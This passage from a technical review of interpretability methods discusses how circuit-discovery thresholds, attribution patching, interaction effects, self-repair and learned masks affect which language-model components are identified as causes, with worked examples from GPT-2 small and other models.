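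*Beyond Patching* also shows that some cutoffs can affect results much more than others. It uses five cutoffs to label each of 168 components as universal, shared by a family of tasks, specific to one task, or mixed. Lowering the cutoff for "universal" from 0.20 to 0.16 changed 36 labels, while changing any of the other four cutoffs by the same proportion changed at most three. A cutoff matters most where many components score close to it, which a researcher can check by moving the cutoff slightly up and down.

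### Different edges, same behaviour

Some edges that appear in one sample and not in another are real but interchangeable, rather than noise. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, a method that searches for a small circuit may keep one on the first sample and the other on the second.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target word next. Because the task is the same whichever words appear, the researchers could vary only how common the words were. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. With three separate samples for each condition, they found 75 circuits across five Pythia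 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on every band, the edges found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Someone who compared only the edges might wrongly conclude that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism. The researchers call this misleading difference between circuits "phantom specialization".

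A test that cannot detect real differences would also have found no effect of word frequency, so the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the procedure detected differences in both the edges and their function in all six. The negative result for word frequency is therefore fairly convincing, although the tests could miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy. They also could not detect specialisation within a component or at particular token positions.

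Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, so their circuits don't show how much gradient scores vary. ACDC is especially likely to make arbitrary choices of this kind, because the order of its tests can decide which of two interchangeable edges it keeps. EAP scores each edge in the intact model, so it might give both edges low scores and drop them. This may partly explain why EAP-IG did so badly in their comparison. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to EAP-IG ranking edges independently, which can leave them disconnected.

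More prompts would not settle which of two interchangeable edges belongs in the circuit, because both answers are correct. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and distinguish it from the instability they measured. Instability can arise because many circuits explain a behaviour equally well, but also because of noise near the cutoff. Testing each circuit on the other samples, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these causes, because interchangeable edges should be useful on those samples and spurious ones should make no difference.

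### Choosing a size from its faithfulness

A researcher can build circuits of several sizes and measure the faithfulness of each, instead of fixing a cutoff in advance. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size shows how much behaviour each additional group of edges recovers. The researcher can then choose the smallest circuit that reaches a target, such as 90% faithfulness, or stop adding edges where the curve levels off.

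This replaces an arbitrary score with a target with a clear meaning, and it accounts for weak edges that matter only in combination. But it does little about spurious edges. Adding 400 edges that have no effect leaves faithfulness unchanged, so a circuit can score highly and still contain them. They make the circuit larger and mislead anyone interpreting it. The prompts used to choose the size should also differ from those used to score the edges, or the curve will partly reflect edges that fit the noise in one sample.

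The test must keep only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that researchers often keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. In their experiments, this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. A reader could conclude from a curve measured this way that a very small set of edges is enough, when most of the accuracy comes from edges outside the set.

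Pareto selection uses the same information without setting a target first. It rules out any circuit for which another is both smaller and closer to the full model. Take three candidates:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.50 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| C | 1,200 | 0.35 |

B is smaller than C and also closer to the model, so there is no reason to choose C. A and B both remain, since A is smaller and B is closer. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried eleven cutoffs for each model, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, and chose among the circuits that remained. The circuit for Pythia-70M kept 33% of the edges and had a divergence of 0.24, while the one for Pythia-1.4B kept 2.6% and had a divergence of 0.50.

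So the Pareto rule removes bad cutoffs, but the researchers still had to choose among the rest. Moving to the next cutoff up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three, but changed how well they transferred between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. That small change in transfer is a better reason to trust the study's conclusion than the selection rule is. The researchers also chose the cutoff on the control condition and applied it to all the bands, so differences between bands could not come from different cutoffs.

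### Keeping edges that survive repetition

Another approach is to repeat the analysis and keep the edges that appear consistently. Nikankin and colleagues looked for edges whose scores reliably have the same sign, since an edge that supports the answer in one sample and opposes it in another may be mostly noise. They found edges with unstable signs in GPT-2 small and also in Qwen-2.5, where 6.5% of edges changed sign across ten samples when the model answered multiple-choice questions.

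1. Draw ten bootstrap samples and compute every edge's score on each.
2. Take the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores.
3. Calculate an interval, mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √10.
4. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a chosen significance threshold, on the positive or the negative side.

Dividing by √10 makes this interval too narrow. Each bootstrap score is an average over a full-sized dataset, so the standard deviation of the ten scores already estimates the standard error. If that standard deviation is 0.004, the usual 95% interval is the mean ± 0.0078, but this formula gives ± 0.0025. With a significance threshold of zero, more than half of all edges with no effect would pass, instead of 5%. Running more bootstraps would narrow the interval further without adding any data.

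Correcting the formula would still leave many spurious edges, because the researcher tests so many. If each of 32,000 edges with no effect has a 5% chance of passing, about 1,600 false positives are expected. To expect only one, the researcher would need a cutoff of about 4.2 standard deviations, or 0.0167 in the earlier illustration. The real edge of 0.012 would exceed that cutoff only about 12% of the time.

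Nikankin and colleagues tested the filter on six combinations of model and task, using the two measures in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The filter improved how strongly the circuits performed the task in all six combinations, but it made the circuits match the full model less closely in four. Removing edges with uncertain signs may discard many weak edges that the model uses, as in the example of 30,000 small effects, though the experiment does not establish that this caused the poorer match.

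A certificate would be stronger than a count of repetitions, because it would prove that a decision cannot change if the data change by less than a stated amount. Voting is one way to get a certificate. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, finds a circuit from each possible subset of 50, and keeps an edge if a majority of those circuits include it. Each prompt is in 5% of the subsets, so replacing one can change at most 5% of the votes. If 90% of the circuits include the edge, at least 55% will still include it after any seven prompts are replaced, so the edge is certain to stay.

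Nobody can run every subset, so the 90% would have to be an estimate with a margin of error. The certificate also accounts only for variation in the data, so an edge that the gradient consistently overestimates will win the vote and be certified even if patching it changes nothing.

### Agreement between thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) repeats the pruning instead of the sampling. It prunes a single attribution graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds and counts how often each edge survives. Edges that survive every time form the core, other edges that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". All the combinations use the same scores, so the extra pruning added only 5.5% to the time needed to compute one graph.

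The choice of combinations matters because, when each smaller circuit lies entirely inside the next, the consensus is always the smallest circuit, and the researcher could have used the strictest setting alone. For example, if three nested settings keep 100, 300 and 900 edges, the edges common to all three are the first 100. *CIRCUS* correctly gives the consensus of nested settings as the strictest setting in its description of the method, but gives it as the loosest in its account of the experiments.

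Parekh avoids nesting by pairing a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and the reverse. One setting keeps nodes up to 60% of cumulative influence and edges up to 99%, while another uses 90% and 95%; lower percentages are stricter. An edge in both circuits has to pass the 60% node threshold and the 95% edge threshold. If the two thresholds acted independently, the consensus would be identical to a single circuit pruned at 60% and 95%. They aren't quite independent, because removing nodes changes the influence of the remaining edges, but the consensus may often be close to that single circuit.

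With nine such settings, the consensus differed from every individual circuit on 42 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on all 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. It could still resemble the circuit from a stricter setting that was not among the nine. The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of all the circuits combined and retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

Parekh also patched the nodes of the consensus circuits with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, on 20 prompts. This shifted the logits towards the other answer by 19.4 on average. Patching the same number of random nodes shifted them by 6.8, and patching nodes matched for influence shifted them by 1.6. The consensus nodes therefore affect the output. Parekh did not patch individual edges, which are what the method counts.

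In a separate analysis with three settings, the correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. A weak correlation is expected because every setting prunes the same scores from the same prompt. An edge with a greatly overestimated score passes every threshold and joins the core, while an edge with a small but real effect may fail most of them and be labeled "noise". Agreement between thresholds shows that an edge's inclusion doesn't depend on one particular cutoff, but it doesn't measure sampling noise or errors in the gradient.

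### Scoring every size at once

For comparing methods, one can avoid choosing a circuit altogether. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues instead summarises the whole curve of faithfulness against size. Nikankin and colleagues define its two measures as follows:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

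Suppose the faithfulness at four equally weighted circuit sizes is 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.0. CPR is their average, 0.925. CMD is the average distance from 1, which is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.225. The circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 overshoots the model's behaviour, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse.

In the 2025 shared task based on this benchmark, Nikankin and colleagues needed a different combination of selection rules for each of the two measures, CPR and CMD. On the test data, each combination beat the standard method on its own measure in four of six cases. Most of the gains were small. For GPT-2 small on IOI, CPR rose from 2.490 to 2.506 and CMD fell from 0.031 to 0.029.

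Averaging over all sizes prevents a method from looking good only because of a convenient cutoff, but it can conceal a difference that matters. Consider two methods with these faithfulness scores:

| Method | Smallest circuit | Second | Third | Largest circuit | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The summaries are equal for A and B, but only A ever reproduces the behaviour completely, and B is far better for someone who wants a very small circuit. These measures can show which scores are generally more useful, but a researcher still has to pick the size of the circuit to study.

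### A conclusion that depends on the level

Elimadi tests whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits, and the answer depends on the level of faithfulness. The study trains GPT-2 small further in two ways, on the same billion tokens. The standard version receives ordinary training, while the robust version also trains on token embeddings that an algorithm has altered to make its predictions worse. Both versions get more than 99% of IOI prompts right.

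The robust model is simpler by one measure, with 1,196 sparse autoencoder features active at the positions that matter for IOI, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. Elimadi compared the circuits by ranking edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts and recording the first circuit size that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard model, edges | Robust model, edges |
|---|---|---|
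| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the faithfulness threshold. At 70%, the standard model's circuit is about half the size of the robust model's. At 85% there is no difference, and at 95% the robust model's circuit is one-eighth the size of the standard model's. Averaging over circuit sizes doesn't resolve this, because the area under the faithfulness curve is higher for the standard model (0.87 against 0.60), even though that model needs far more edges to reach 95%.

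The result at 95% is more reliable than the result at 70%. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so a count of 1,000 means that the curve crossed the target somewhere between 512 and 1,000. At 70%, the two models could therefore differ by a single edge. When Elimadi repeated the training on another collection of text, the order at 70% reversed, with 1,000 edges for the standard model and 512 for the robust one. At 95%, even with this uncertainty, the standard model needs at least four times as many edges as the robust one. The gap also held on the second collection, where the standard model needed 8,000 edges and the robust one needed 2,000. All six robust versions trained on the first collection needed 2,000.

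Elimadi counts a subgraph as a circuit only if it keeps at least 85% of the behaviour, which excludes the 70% result from the comparison. This is sensible, because a subgraph that loses 30% of the behaviour is a doubtful explanation of it. But there is still a tie at 85% and a large gap at 95%, so the rule only narrows the disagreement.

What the count at 95% measures is also uncertain. The standard model's 16,000 edges are about half of its graph. Its computation may be that spread out, or EAP-IG may have ranked a few important edges so low that the circuit had to grow very large to include them. In earlier tests by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG's IOI circuits levelled off well below those from exact patching, so a systematic ranking error is plausible. Ranking both models' edges by exact patching would distinguish between these explanations, and GPT-2 small is small enough to make this feasible.

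## Why a large attribution need not be an important cause

Suppose a head has an attribution score of 0.8 on IOI, among the highest in the model. It is tempting to conclude that the head is an important part of how the model chooses "Mary". That inference needs four premises:

1. The score matches the patching effect.
2. The effect for this prompt pair and metric holds more widely.
3. Effects measured one at a time show what matters jointly.
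4. What changes the output is part of the mechanism that normally produces it.

The approximation errors described earlier are differences between a component's attribution score and its patching effect. Computing every patching effect exactly would remove these errors, but the other three premises could still fail.

### What both prompts share

A component that produces the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts has an attribution score and a patching effect of zero, however much the model depends on it. Changing the corrupted prompt can therefore change which components are listed as important.

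*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from IOI in GPT-2 small. When the corrupted prompt contains three different names, the induction head L5H5 ranks second of 144 heads under exact patching. When the corruption swaps the names instead, L5H5 and the circuit's three other induction heads all drop out of the top 26. These heads help detect that a name has occurred twice. A name still occurs twice after a swap, so the two prompts differ much less in what these heads respond to.

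A baseline of zero has the opposite problem, because it assigns attribution to signals that never vary. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and selected 12 neurons whose removal had large effects. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the logit difference between the options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

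The reason is that the neurons' activations hardly changed from one question to the next. A neuron's typical deviation from its average was 0.12, and its typical magnitude was 2.53. With the same gradient, a baseline of zero would give scores about twenty times as large as a baseline taken from another question. The model needs this nearly constant signal to answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about Paris. The group would still have passed several common checks, since it beat the random control and lowered the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions.

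Even a component whose effect holds across many prompts may not be specific to the behaviour under study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of heads and MLPs shared most of their components across tasks, even when the tasks were unrelated, so a high-scoring MLP may matter for nearly everything the model does. Circuits made of neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks, but they were much less consistent within a single task. A high-scoring neuron may therefore matter for one set of prompts and not for another set from the same task.

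### Two components at once

Suppose the metric is max(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. This is an OR gate like those described earlier. Corrupting either component alone changes nothing, so each has a patching effect of zero, but corrupting both reduces the metric from 1 to 0.

If the metric is *ab* instead, which is an AND gate, corrupting either component removes the whole output, so each has an effect of 1. The effects add up to 2, but corrupting both also lowers the metric by only 1. Starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring activations reverses the two results:

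| Metric | Direction | Effect of *a* | Effect of *b* | Effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | Corrupting | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(*a*, *b*) | Restoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *ab* | Corrupting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *ab* | Restoring | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching in both directions would find *a* and *b* in either case, but it can fail for other metrics. Suppose the metric is max(*a*, *b*) × *c*, again with every activation at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting only *a* leaves the metric at 1 because *b* is still 1, and restoring only *a* leaves it at 0 because *c* is still 0. Both directions therefore miss *a*, and they miss *b* for the same reason.

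Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two directions an interaction effect:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction is −1 for either component of max(*a*, *b*) and +1 for either component of *ab*. It can also be large in a real model. Restoring L9H9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the 12th-largest drop. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. These are exact patching effects, so a better gradient estimate would not remove the discrepancy between them.

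The size of the interaction depends on how much the component changes between prompts, how much the rest of the model changes, and how curved the later computation is. When the prompts are very similar, the two directions mostly agree. On subject–verb agreement, where one word changes from singular to plural, the rank correlation between them was 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On IOI with three different names it was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

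Groups of components also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads have no single contribution, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. Corrupting them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, because they were then pushing towards the wrong name.

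Interactions can also be negligible. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports ablating three groups of heads separately and in combination. A model that added the groups' effects explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and including every interaction raised this to 57.8%. Single effects can therefore still be useful despite the examples above, but the researcher has to measure some joint effects to find out whether they are.

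### Self-repair

Some redundancy appears only after an intervention. In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablation, so the output changes less than it would if their behavior stayed the same. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this for the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

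Layer normalisation could produce some of this compensation. Removing a head's output can make the residual stream shorter, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Gong and colleagues checked this by holding the scaling factor at its original value. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of it. They also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were compensating.

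In the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. When it does, no score computed from those quantities can tell them apart. Gong and colleagues tested how well several methods ranked the eight backups above the other heads, using the area under the curve, where 0.5 is random guessing. Attribution patching scored 0.650, EAP-IG 0.581 and the GradDrop version of AtP* 0.665. Exact ablation of one head at a time scored 0.603, so the problem isn't limited to gradient methods.

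Their own method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by the increase. In the max(*a*, *b*) example, the effect of *b* rises from 0 to 1 once *a* is removed, while the effect of an irrelevant component stays at 0. Ranking heads this way raised the area to 0.941. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

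The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know which components to remove. The evidence is also weaker outside the documented IOI backups. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the increase in importance agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

"Backup" may also be a misleading name for some of these heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three that had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they were apparently contributing in parallel. Another head, L10H2, behaved more like a true backup, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

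One can prevent the other components from responding instead of removing the main ones. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) hold later components at their clean values while patching earlier ones, and average over many choices of what to hold fixed. Ordinary patching gave the name movers as a group an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With later components held fixed, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The new order matches the accepted account of the circuit, but these effects describe a model that cannot adapt, so they don't show what happens when someone removes the name movers from a model that can.

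### Mueller's argument about causes

Mueller traces these problems to the definition of a cause that patching relies on. Under the counterfactual theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an effect would not have happened without its cause. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it, then by this test neither rock caused it to break, just as neither soldier in Pearl's example killed the prisoner. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined.

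Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause acts first and keeps the other from having an effect. For example, one rock may arrive first and leave nothing for the other to hit. Backup heads are an example of preemption. A researcher who has found the first cause can remove it and look for what takes over. With overdetermination, the researcher may not find a first cause to remove, because ablating any one component has little or no effect.

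Choosing the smallest circuit does not resolve the ambiguity. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), nodes A and B both copy an input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A and one containing only B both reproduce every output. The two circuits are the same size, and swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged. An intervention can distinguish either circuit from the true one. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Mueller likewise recommends switching components on where they are normally off, as well as ablating them where they are on. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which components to force.

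Mueller also argues that causes don't always chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive.

We can write this as a small network. Let *A* be 1 if there is a boulder and 0 if not, let *B* = *A* represent ducking, and let survival be 1 − *A*(1 − *B*). With the boulder, survival is 1. If we set *B* to 0 and keep *A* at 1, survival falls to 0, so ducking has an effect of 1. If we set *A* to 0 and let *B* change with it, survival is still 1, so the boulder's total effect is 0. A graph would still show a strong edge from *A* to *B* and another from *B* to the output.

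Gradient attribution makes the mistake worse. Substituting *B* = *A* makes survival equal to 1 − *A* + *A*², which has a slope of 1 at *A* = 1. The boulder's attribution score is therefore 1, the same as ducking's, although removing the boulder changes nothing. Exact patching would give the boulder the correct score of 0, but it wouldn't stop someone from reading the two edges as a chain.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that a chain is guaranteed if *A* can produce every value of *B* and every path from *A* to the output passes through *B*. Single heads and features are unlikely to meet these conditions, because the residual stream carries information around each one. Mueller therefore suggests reading an edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

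Missing a few causes can matter even when the search space is very large. Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed causes would not be a random sample. A redundant cause should still have a small effect, since effects in networks are continuous, but researchers then apply a threshold that treats causes with small effects as absent.

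The second reply is less convincing if most effects in networks are additive, and Mueller acknowledges that they usually are. According to Mueller, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. The interchangeable attention scores that Edin and colleagues later found are probably the closest example so far, since removing two together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

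Yavuz's results on neurons look like overdetermination but may have a simpler explanation. The answer to "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" is Scar. When Yavuz set 12 neurons to their activations from a question about who the main character is, the model preferred "Simba" instead. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this kind of patch changed the preferred answer on 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

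Purely additive effects can produce the same result. If the right answer leads by 1.5 logits and four neurons each contribute 1, any two of them are enough to change the answer. The four neurons therefore form two separate pairs that work, although each neuron has a clear effect of its own. Yavuz's data fit this explanation fairly well. Separate subsets existed on 13 of 15 questions where the lead was below 4 logits, but on only 4 of 13 where it was larger. The sum of the neurons' individual effects also explained most of the variation between subsets, although the subsets' actual effects were about 20% smaller than the sum on average. But Yavuz chose the neurons by their individual effects, which would tend to exclude truly redundant ones.

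### When exact patching gives zero

Researchers usually judge gradient scores by how well they match exact patching. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, found a case where exact patching was the worse guide. They used cross-layer transcoders for two models and patched the active features one at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, an average of 5,190 features were active on a prompt, counting each token position separately, but only about 185 had any effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, about 255 of 4,188 active features had an effect.

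They then ranked the features once by these exact effects and once by a gradient score, and each time kept only the highest-ranked ones. The table shows the KL divergence (lower is better) from the original model's predictions on IOI in Gemma-2-2B.

| Features kept | Ranked by exact patching | Ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
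| 800 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Exact patching was better than the gradient ranking at choosing the top 50 features. After about 185 features, all the remaining patching effects were zero, so the order was effectively random. Features further down the gradient ranking continued to improve the match, and many of these must have had no effect when patched alone. Exact patching, the usual gold standard, can therefore miss features that matter in combination.

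Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy and compensation between features but did not test this separately. Redundancy alone would usually leave a small effect, because a backup seldom compensates perfectly. Rounding may explain some of the zeros. Yavuz had to repeat one experiment with 32-bit numbers because 16-bit logits were too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons. Thousands of effects too small to measure could still add up to a large one. Patching a feature at a position before the first changed word also can't have an effect, because its activation is the same on both prompts.

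For the function max(*a*, *b*), a gradient might reveal an effect that a single patch misses. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be 0.9, and suppose corrupting either one sets it to 0. Corrupting *a* alone lowers the maximum by only 0.1, but the slope with respect to *a* is 1, so its attribution score is 1. This score badly overestimates the effect of patching *a* alone, though it happens to equal the effect of patching both. The score for *b* is 0, so attribution identifies only one of the two causes.

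Chen and colleagues also tried to measure joint effects directly. They patched each feature just below the cutoff together with each of eight features above it, then subtracted the two individual effects from the joint effect. A feature for words beginning with J and another for given names had a larger joint effect than the sum of their individual effects. The J feature and a feature for the name "Jacob" had a smaller one, which suggests that they overlap. Moving features with positive interactions above the cutoff lowered the divergence from 0.91 to 0.82 with 50 features, but made no difference with 200. The method tests only pairs, so it would miss a feature that matters only when two others are also present.

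### Changing the output without producing it

A component can have a large, real effect without helping the model reach its answer. In GPT-2 small, corrupting L10H7 raises the logit difference on IOI by 1.25, over four times as much as corrupting the name mover L9H9 lowers it. A threshold on absolute scores would select L10H7 well before L9H9, even though L10H7 reduces the model's preference for the right answer, "Mary". L10H7 belongs in an account of everything the model does on this prompt, but it is not a cause of the right answer.

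The role of L10H7 also depends on the other heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that corrupting L8H6, which normally helps keep the name movers from attending to "John", halves the harm L10H7 does. Once the name movers are removed, L10H7 starts to support the right name. A negative score therefore describes what a head does in the intact model, not a fixed property of the head.

Some patches change the output mainly by disrupting it. In the Lion King experiment and others like it, patching in activations from the matching simpler question typically lowered the right answer's lead by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size. Activations from an unrelated question lowered it by about 0.9 times. So perhaps half of the effect required no information about Simba. A random-neuron control doesn't reveal this, because it changes which neurons the researcher patches, not what the patch contains.

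The replacement value may also be one the model never produces. Mueller cites an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, so mean ablation puts the neurons in a state that no text would cause. The response of later layers to that state may reveal little about ordinary processing. Using a real activation from a corrupted prompt reduces the problem but does not remove it, because that activation may never occur together with the clean values around it.

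### Scores as a first filter

People often reply that scores only need to suggest candidates for exact patching, as Nanda proposed. Patching would show that the boulder has no effect, for example, and Parekh's controls showed that the nodes *CIRCUS* selected did affect the output.

But checking the components that pass the filter cannot recover one that the filter dropped. Patching the rejected components one at a time doesn't always help either. In the max(*a*, *b*) example, neither component would appear to matter, while for *ab*, each would appear responsible for the entire output. Patching again after removing the known components, as in conditional co-ablation, can find some of what the filter missed. However, this depends on having found the right components first, and it doesn't establish that the newly found ones are part of the normal mechanism.

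### Learning which components to keep

Learned masks judge components together. Every component or edge gets a number *m* between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its clean activation to keep:

activation used = *m* × clean value + (1 − *m*) × corrupted value

The researcher runs the model with all the masks in place and adjusts them by gradient descent. The training objective rewards preserving the behaviour and penalises keeping too many components. Because all the masks apply together, the loss reflects their interactions. In the *ab* example, keeping only one component preserves nothing, so training favours keeping both.

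Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) learns masks for edges. The method in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) learns masks for nodes, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to individual neurons. Its circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small dropped 76% of the heads and half of the MLPs but still predicted the right name 95.8% of the time. An Edge Pruning circuit dropped 43% of the heads and no MLPs, and was right 95.2% of the time. The EAP circuit in the comparison was never right on IOI, although EAP reached 90% and 97% accuracy on two other tasks.

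Most mask methods need a separate training run for each circuit size. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a single ranking that works for every size.

1. Choose a random budget *k*, the number of components to keep.
2. Add the same constant to every component's score, then apply the logistic function. Choose the constant so that the resulting masks sum to *k*.
3. Run the model with these masks and measure the loss.
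4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of one gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Increasing the budget raises every mask but never changes their order, so the circuits are nested. The edge version of this method ranked first on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, with an average performance score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

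Learned masks still can't credit what both prompts share. If the clean and corrupted activations are the same, changing *m* has no effect on the model, so the mask receives no gradient through it. Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, one step of ordinary gradient descent from equal scores gives the same ranking as a form of integrated gradients. Further training can account for interactions that the first step misses, but it uses the same prompt pairs.

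A mask also selects components that are enough to produce the behaviour, but these may not include every cause. For max(*a*, *b*), keeping one component preserves the whole output, and keeping the other as well only adds to the penalty. Training will therefore drop one of them, and when they are identical the choice is arbitrary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves more generally that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit includes every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate.

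Searching for the components whose removal does the most damage has the opposite weakness. The search has to remove both *a* and *b* to affect max(*a*, *b*), but for *ab* it can stop after finding either one. *Slaying the Hydra* describes one such method, JuntaLearner, which learns the sets of heads that do the most damage when patched, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. The table compares it with other methods, averaged over 15 model-task combinations. The scores give more weight to small circuits, and higher is better.

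| Method | Faithfulness | Damage when removed | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The Matryoshka circuits were nearly as faithful as the most faithful ones, but removing them did less damage, and a larger share of that damage was to other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say this is because of the training objective. Matryoshka attribution patches everything outside the circuit, while their method patches the circuit itself.

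Exact patching of single heads did almost as well as JuntaLearner, even though it ignores interactions. This is good evidence that, at least for ranking heads, interactions often matter less than the small examples suggest. But on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner gave better average results and took about 15 minutes, compared with up to 97 for exact patching. Holding later components fixed to prevent self-repair made the learned circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama. It helped only on Qwen3-1.7B, where it made them more specific to the task but less faithful.

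Finally, a trained mask may create a solution that the full model doesn't use. Haider and colleagues warn that pruning can find such accidental solutions, especially when it replaces activations with zeros or averages. They use corrupted prompts because these push towards the wrong answer, which makes an accidental solution less likely but doesn't rule it out.

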